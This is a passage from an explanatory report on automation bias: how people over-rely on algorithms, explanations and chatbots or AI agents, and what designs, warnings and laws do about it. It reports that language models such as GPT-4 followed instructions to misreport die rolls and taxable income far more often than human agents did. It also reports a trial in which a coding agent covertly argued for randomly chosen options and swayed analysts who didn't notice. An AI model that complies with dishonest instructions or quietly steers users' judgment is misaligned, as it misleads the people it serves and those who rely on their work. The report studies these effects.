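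Omitted payoffs also change the rule for when to check. The haulage firm stopped checking when its planner was wrong only 2% of the time, because a £5 check then saved an average of £3.20. Suppose each wrong route costs other people £300 on top of the firm's £200, perhaps because a lorry stuck at a low bridge holds up traffic. The full loss is then £500, and a check that fixes 80% of errors saves

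0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8,

which is more than the £5 it costs. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from about 3.1% to 1.25%.

The firm still has no financial reason to check. Over 1,000 trips, checking would prevent 16 wrong routes and save other people £4,800, but it would leave the firm £1,800 worse off. The firm would check only if it had to pay for the harm or if its managers cared about it.

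Even a careful check can miss an omission if it covers the wrong thing. A dispatcher who recalculates the planner's travel times won't learn from them that the fastest route passes a primary school just as the children are leaving. Likewise, the woman could confirm every inspection result on the care-home site and still book Ashgrove.

### Leaving honesty out of the instructions

Users can also leave something out when they tell a machine what to aim for, as designers did in the cases above. The Max Planck Institute's article summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, and others delegated the report to a machine.

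| How people reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly dishonest or dishonest player's data to train the machine | About half |
| Set a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

People cheated more when they could be vaguer about what the machine should do. Someone who writes a rule has to specify that a two should become a six, whereas someone who asks for profit never has to mention a false number. Part of the difference may come from the seven-point scale on which people set the goal, because one end was full accuracy and people often avoid the ends of a scale. But that can't explain why between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could.

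The experiments suggest that delegation makes it easier to pursue f without looking at g. Over-reliance is the wrong term for this, since many participants presumably understood what "maximize profit" would lead to.

A human assistant may restore the missing value. In further studies, researchers gave instructions written by participants to both human agents and the language model GPT-4. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty about the die roll, 42% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human agents who refused risked losing a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 behaved much like GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's instructions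 that explicitly forbade cheating in the task, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

People also ask chatbots directly what the right thing to do is. In an experiment published in 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received arguments on both sides. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of the arguments and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. People tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About 80% said the argument had not influenced them.

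The dilemma has no agreed answer, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after reading a good argument, so the experiment can't show that people relied on the advice too much. But the same chatbot had produced arguments for both sides, so each person's view depended partly on luck. Most people didn't notice that the advice had influenced them, so they had no reason to look for what it left out.

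Chatbots may also favor inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tests language models for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. This differs from an omission error. A model with this bias might advise the woman to leave her father where he is simply because moving him is an action. The tests try to separate this preference from a judgment about which outcome is better. They measure the models' answers, not what people do after reading them, so harm to users is plausible but still needs a separate experiment.

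### When to overrule

People who overrule a recommendation often add noise or prejudice, though they usually say that it missed something about the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges treating equally risky defendants differently. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

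Those figures describe judges' decisions in general. The evidence on overrides comes from the bail study described earlier, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), in which nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have.

Users can reintroduce a racial gap that a tool's designers have reduced, as judges did with New York's newer bail tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped to develop it, report that it recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white ones, compared with 32% and 41% under the old tool. Some of the improvement came from a much more generous cut-off, which leaves less room for a gap. The judges then turned the nearly equal recommendations into a three-point gap in favour of white defendants.

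Having more information than the algorithm is therefore not enough to improve on its recommendations. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two judges who both see something the algorithm lacks. One interprets it correctly and corrects the algorithm's mistakes, while the other misinterprets it and would have done better to ignore it, though both may feel equally confident.

The f + g model suggests a stricter test. The person should be able to name something the recommender left out, and it should favor the other option by more than the recommended option's lead. The woman passes, because visits and the dog are worth 20 points more at Beechwood, and Ashgrove leads by six. She would fail if she rejected Ashgrove for a weak inspection report, because Ashgrove's score already includes it. She needs to see the scores to apply the test, since the label "best" doesn't show how large the lead is. An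 official should also be willing to apply the same reason to everyone. If a judge finds steady employment reassuring only in white defendants, the override is prejudice.

The case against overriding an algorithm is much stronger for predictions than for values. Meehl's clinician needed a fact as clear as a broken leg to override the formula because it was better at predicting what the patient would do. The woman has a different aim and doesn't claim to predict inspection results better than the site. No evidence about the accuracy of f can show that she is wrong to have that aim. A judge can also accept that a score is accurate and still refuse to use it because the defendant had no chance to contest it. But anyone who appeals to another aim should expect someone to check whether their overrides serve it, as the 2018 bail study did with violence and race.

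## From 2019: attempts to make people check

Many computer scientists hoped that explanations would help people spot a program's errors and overrule it more wisely, because a bad reason would reveal a bad recommendation. Suppose a program labels a beer review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the label. If it highlights praise for the bottle but not a complaint about the taste, the reader knows to overrule it.

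In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in the recent experiments they reviewed, the AI did better still on its own. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People who agree more often with a system that is more accurate than they are will improve, even if they ignore its explanations.

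Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%.

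Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so people did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. Explanations of this kind give only reasons for the AI's answer, so they can persuade people even when nobody intends them to.

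### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that explanations had failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Such an explanation does not reduce c, the effort of a check in the rule described earlier. They tested this with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

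In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which took much longer to solve by hand, the path reduced over-reliance. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following it was hard work. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

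People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right. The bonus in Beck's experiment on emissions figures had no such effect, but it was worth much less. Together, the results suggest that people respond to rewards for accuracy if they are large enough to notice.

The mazes show that a useful explanation has to let people check the answer, which few explanations can do. Anyone can follow a path through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. But a wrong diagnosis can come with true statements about the patient, so checking those statements may not reveal the error. A route planner could let a lorry driver check its route by displaying the height of the lowest bridge next to the height of the lorry. A paragraph about how it weighs traffic and distance would not help the driver notice that the bridge is too low.

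### Reasons for a diagnosis

Language models can produce reasons for almost any answer, so doctors now see far more explanations than they did in 2020. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of output from GPT-4, an older model, on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, and one group worked without the model's output.

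| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | Improvement over working alone | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant. In the last column, radiologists who read the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or none of it. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors.

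Some of the improvement probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it produced its reasoning step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases, and results were still better with the reasoning in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. The reasoning may well help a little, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps by exposing mistakes.

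The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly. Doctors routinely list alternatives to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, yet the radiologists who saw GPT-4's list usually gave its first entry even when it was wrong. This is less alarming than it looks, because some of them would have made the same mistake without GPT-4, and because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats, so the errors in the lists may have been harder to spot.

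Explanations can also change how people feel about their own part in a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer negative consultations. But they also thought it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility, and people with those beliefs made more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often correct advice fixed a mistake.

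Only the explanations were randomly assigned in this experiment. The links from transparency to trust, responsibility and errors rest on what people reported, so other differences between people might explain them. The result fits the link between responsibility and errors in Skitka's flight simulation.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Technical explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that get people to verify the advice themselves. Because they excluded conference papers such as Bansal's, their review adds largely separate evidence for a similar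 conclusion.

### Making people think first

Designers can try to get people to think before they accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three versions. In one, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, which gave them time to form a view. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

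The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people picked the right one. The last row follows from the other two and is not in the paper.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
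| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Unlike the medical experiments described earlier, this one compared forcing directly with showing the advice immediately. None of the three versions of forcing did significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait briefly.

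Forcing didn't improve the overall score, because people also rejected more good advice. It added about 19 right answers per 100 wrong AI suggestions and removed about five per 100 right ones. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. The five is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but a good recommender is wrong far less often than one time in five. A hospital or a haulage firm would therefore want to use forcing only on cases where errors are common or especially harmful.

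Making people check also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to a working day, and people who answer first have to do the whole task themselves before they get any help. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people caught more errors with the designs they liked less and trusted less, although the average ratings for liking and trust differed only slightly. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may therefore pick one that leads people to miss more errors.

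The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people's accuracy on the full task, which included finding a good replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose only from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for this worry depends on the measure.

### Showing confidence

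A recommender could help people decide which answers to check by displaying its confidence in each one. In Bansal's experiments, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. Someone with time to check only half the reviews could have checked those 25 and had a chance to catch nearly all the mistakes.

People who saw the confidence figure did well in that experiment, but everyone with AI help saw it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the figure contributed. Buçinca and colleagues tested it separately by adding a message with the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. People who saw the message did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

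Confidence figures are also useful only if they are accurate. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews produced unreliable figures, which they had to correct before the experiment. Even accurate figures don't flag the eighth mistake, which the AI made with high confidence. People are less likely to catch it if they relax when the figure is high, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal's experiment did.

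### Warnings and absorbed bias

Telling people that a system makes mistakes is easier than redesigning it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments and also examined whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is removed. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

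The table shows how often people misjudged samples of the kind that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | AI on, warned | AI on, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2: General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3: Same general warning | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

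In the third experiment, people who never received the AI's advice misjudged only 4% of these samples in the first part and 6% in the second. The others had therefore learned a mistake from the AI and kept making it without the AI's help.

Warnings appeared effective in the first two experiments, but the third, which repeated the second with an extra comparison group, showed almost no benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after it was turned off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

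Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They misjudged 20% of the samples with the AI on. The researchers conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance.

Not knowing the error rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. People in the first experiment who had received no information followed many of the AI's mistakes, even though they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. People can't work out from an overall rate which recommendation to doubt. Warning them about the kind of sample the AI misjudged would probably have worked much better, but a company that knew this much about its system's errors could often fix them instead.

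### Choosing job applicants

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning with a reminder of responsibility. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

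One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A second group read that European data-protection law gives applicants a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing. This group also read that participants were responsible for the choice and would have to answer questions about their reasons. A third group received only basic instructions.

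| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the most detailed pages, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to look at more pages but not to choose significantly better applicants. However, all the groups chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. The people who were warned still thought they had chosen better. This could be a drawback of warnings, because someone who feels they have checked thoroughly may defend a bad choice more firmly. People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, but they may simply have been more careful.

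People given the responsibility notice reported feeling more responsible, but it had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people have to justify how they decided, not when they answer only for the result. That explanation doesn't fit very well, since this group expected to explain their reasoning. The students in Skitka's later experiment also made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. A simpler possibility is that a paragraph of law is a weak form of accountability. Accountability would be stronger if an employer reviewed ten decisions a month and asked about each one.

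### Training and planted errors

Letting people experience a system's failures may work better than telling them about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite process control experiments in which people whose computer aid had failed during training relied on it less afterwards. That fits the checking rule, because people who have seen errors expect more errors. But the effect should fade if the system then works well for months. People may also come to rely on the system too little, as when people in Dietvorst's experiments abandoned a model that forecast better than they did.

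Explaining automation bias to people is less effective. In Skitka's study of crews, it reduced only commission errors, in which people follow incorrect automated advice. Physicians who had taken a course on AI were still misled by ChatGPT's mistakes.

Kupfer and colleagues propose repeating the experience of failure by deliberately adding errors to a system at work and pointing them out when people miss them, but they didn't test this. It may be most useful as a measurement, because an employer knows the right answer for each planted error and can count how many the staff catch, which isn't possible from an ordinary log of accepted recommendations.

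Planting errors to make people check can backfire. The haulage firm's better planner is wrong on 2% of trips, and a £5 check pays for itself only if the error rate is above 3.1%. If the firm plants errors on another 2% of trips, its staff will see errors about 4% of the time and start checking every route. But only the real errors cost money, so checking loses the firm £1,800 over 1,000 trips. The firm also has to make sure that no driver sets off on a route with a planted error.

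### Whether the pair beats the better partner

All these measures aim to make a person and a recommender do better together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, comparing each pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, the pair did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

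The average includes both gains and losses. Adding the AI improved people's results where they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse where the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can tell when advice is wrong, while someone who is worse at it than the AI often can't. According to Vicente and Matute, the analysis also found that explanations made no significant difference to the pairs' performance.

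*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents, which find new experiments, extract the results and add them to the analysis with very little human involvement. In October 2026 the gap was 0.35 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.52. This range overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the pairs may not have got worse. But as AI systems improve, they will be better than people at more tasks, and adding a person has tended to reduce accuracy in such tasks.

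A human-AI pair can be useful even if it scores lower than the better partner would alone. For example, AI can help a doctor make better diagnoses even if the AI alone would be more accurate still. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because whichever partner scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck. And measuring accuracy against known answers leaves out anything the recommender wasn't built to consider, which is often why an organisation wants a person involved.

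### Oversight by law

Lawmakers have tried to require people to check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the article calls automation bias. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

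Awareness is a modest requirement. Vicente and Matute and Kupfer tried to create it with warnings, with mixed results at best. Kupfer's responsibility notice quoted an existing European rule on automated decisions and had no measurable effect. Romeo and Conti say that neither that law nor the AI Act deals adequately with automation bias.

In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a deeper objection to rules that require human oversight. They assume that people can recognise a bad recommendation, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. When people can't, the rule makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person using it. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it.

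One reply is that people can oversee a system under the right conditions. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, because they had time, experience and access to the records. Vicente and Matute likewise want the law to specify the conditions for effective oversight, though they admit that researchers don't yet know what those conditions are.

The reply is a good argument against giving up on oversight, but it doesn't refute Green's demand for evidence. Allegheny's staff were much less successful with scores that were too high than with scores that were too low, and nobody would have known this without recalculating the scores. Before relying on its staff, an agency could get similar evidence by giving them past cases with known errors and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

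## From 2023: advice from chatbots and AI agents

An agency can plant known errors only where it knows the right answers. Since chatbots came into wide use in 2023, people have also been getting advice on questions with no agreed answer. Suppose the haulage firm asks an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, whether its driver-training scheme is worth keeping. The agent decides whether to judge the scheme by accidents or by fuel costs, picks the drivers to compare, does the calculations, recommends an answer and argues for it. The route planner, by contrast, only ranked routes between two places the driver had chosen.

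*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes delegating a whole task from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out actions for the user. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks.

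People who delegate may still keep the larger decisions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's own coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model sorted the decisions into these two kinds, and the line between them is blurry. For example, the choice of which drivers to compare may look like a detail of how to do an analysis, but it can reverse the conclusion.

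### A coin flip in place of a right answer

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published a randomised trial of this assumption, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts experienced in measuring cause and effect to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The analysts had to estimate the effect of an advice programme that a fictional farming cooperative had run for some of its members, and recommend extending or ending it.

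*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they faced, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences, or compare how results had changed over time. They could assess all the members or only the enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

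Choices like these can determine whether the programme looks like a success or a failure. If it raised a farm's yield by 10% and the farm's costs by 20%, yield per hectare rose by 10% but yield per unit of cost fell by about 8%.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. They did not tell the analysts about the coin flips, and none of the analysts guessed.

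The coin flips allowed the researchers to measure the agent's influence without knowing which option was right. Let a be the share of analysts who choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and b the share who choose it when the agent favours the other measure. Analysts may prefer yield per hectare for reasons of their own, but that preference raises a and b equally. The difference, a − b, is therefore the agent's effect. With two groups of equal size, the rate of agreement with the agent is

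½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b).

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, an effect of 72 percentage points. This means that about 72 choices in 100 depended on the coin flip. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and half of them matched the agent's option by chance. Researchers can't separate these chance matches from the choices that depended on the coin flip using an ordinary log of accepted recommendations.

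The researchers had registered four measurements. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's position had no effect.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's position | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
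| Switching after taking a side | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and may be due to chance. But by then the agent had already influenced the analysis behind the recommendation. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and a pattern found in 50 recommendations may be weaker in new data.

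Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account by KIberblick, a German site about AI. This figure is probably based on only a few dozen cases. The agent stated its position first on 77% of the 200 decisions, so the analyst took a side first on at most 46, and the agent would have agreed with the analyst on about half of those.

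### Persuaded, or just going along

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% sounds worse than it is. A good reason for measuring yield per hectare is still good if it came from an AI agent, and an analyst who had learned it from a textbook wouldn't usually mention the textbook. But the figure does show that an employer can't detect the agent's influence by reading the analysts' explanations. Asking the analysts directly might not work either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which false listing prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted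 that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it.

The trial doesn't show whether the analysts deferred to the agent or found its arguments convincing. Repeating its arguments is consistent with being persuaded, but analysts who had deferred would also repeat them, because they had heard no others. A further experiment could give some analysts only the agent's preference and others only its arguments. Analysts who followed the preference without seeing any arguments would be deferring.

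Even if the arguments did persuade them, most analysts heard a good case for only one option, which a coin flip had chosen. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Unlike in the shopping experiments, where advisers with hidden aims pushed bad options, neither option here was bad. An analyst with no strong view therefore lost little by accepting the agent's, but a reader of the report is misled if they believe that an expert weighed both options.

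The trial is limited as evidence about ordinary work because it had only 50 participants and one task, with invented data and no real farmers. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The agent was also told to take a side, which may have made it argue harder than usual. These conditions could have made the analysts easier to sway than experts working on a familiar problem.

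Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Researchers who register late may have seen some results and can choose the analysis that suits them. Late registration is very unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the weaker results.

The trial also can't show whether the analysts would have done better alone, because the researchers randomised the agent's position, not whether people had an agent. Analysts who choose to work without AI are a poor comparison group because they may be more experienced or more confident in their methods.

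### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Experiments with known answers can show when following an AI does harm. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a little-known animation, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not be justified as sensible use of a reliable tool.

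In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers. The repeat produced the fall from 44% to 3% mentioned earlier. In the next three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded these participants of the payment before every question. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

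| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, 10 cents at stake | AI, 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

People with AI gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they must also have used it on questions they would otherwise have answered themselves. On at least 15% of questions, they gave a wrong answer where they would have been right without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, they were still far more confident than people without AI.

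With money at stake, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, gave more right answers and said "I don't know" more often. But at the rates in the table, people with AI would still have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it and nothing for anyone who said "I don't know" every time.

In the final experiment, the wrong answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in many search engines. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. When money was at stake, they declined 7%, compared with 39% without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

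Shaw and Nave (2026) call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither rewards nor time pressure removed the effect. "Surrender" may be too strong a word, because a 10-cent stake in the film experiments raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%, so people could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to.

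### What wrong answers can't show

Experiments built on wrong advice can't show whether AI does more good than harm, because they leave out the questions where it helps. The film questions were also unusually hard for the model the researchers used. When they tried the same questions on three leading models of mid-2026, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

When no money was at stake, wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by about 18 points, from 27.5% to 9.2%. If right advice had raised the share to 80%, a gain of 52.5 points, the AI would have to be wrong about three times in four before access to it reduced the number of right answers. This rough calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know", which would be a mistake for a doctor choosing a drug dose.

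To find the net effect, researchers need to compare people who have AI with people who work in the usual way, on tasks where the AI makes its normal share of errors. Such comparisons, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call human uplift studies, usually assign people at random. For example, Bono (2025) reports a trial at Microsoft in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, in which security analysts sorted emails that users had reported as attempts to steal their passwords or data. Analysts who worked with Microsoft's agent were 77% more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product too, but emails of this kind have a right answer. The result is compatible with the film experiments, because people who follow an agent closely will do well when it is usually right.

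### Finishing work without understanding it

An agent can also produce more work than its user has time to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while they worked with a coding agent. The group included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task for which the company had given job applicants several days.

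Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for that information. The agent tended to build the stand-in from the same facts it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, and then uses working hours to predict who is likely to leave. The model will be almost perfectly accurate but will reveal nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this fault in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed.

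The more participants delegated to the agent, the more of the task they finished and the less they understood. Those who could explain their work well had completed 30% of the task on average, while the others had completed 76%. Two designers finished everything but couldn't explain how their model worked or point out that the data didn't record who had left. Participants who knew more about data science understood about twice as much on average, though three of the eight scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole job to three additional agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

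The 30-minute limit makes this trade-off look steeper than it would be over several days. Skilled people may also have delegated less because they had more to contribute, in which case delegation didn't cause all of the difference in understanding. The agent didn't cause every missed error, since participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI and none noticed that its text misdescribed its figures. People who understood their work did not produce significantly more valid notebooks.

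Participants' trust in AI before the session predicted how confident they would be in the result, but not how good the result was. Seven of the 12 less experienced participants took a smaller part in the work than they had said they usually did, and none took a larger one. They had described their normal work and this task was unfamiliar, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that employers should be wary of relying on staff to report how closely they supervise an agent.

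### What an assistant could do differently

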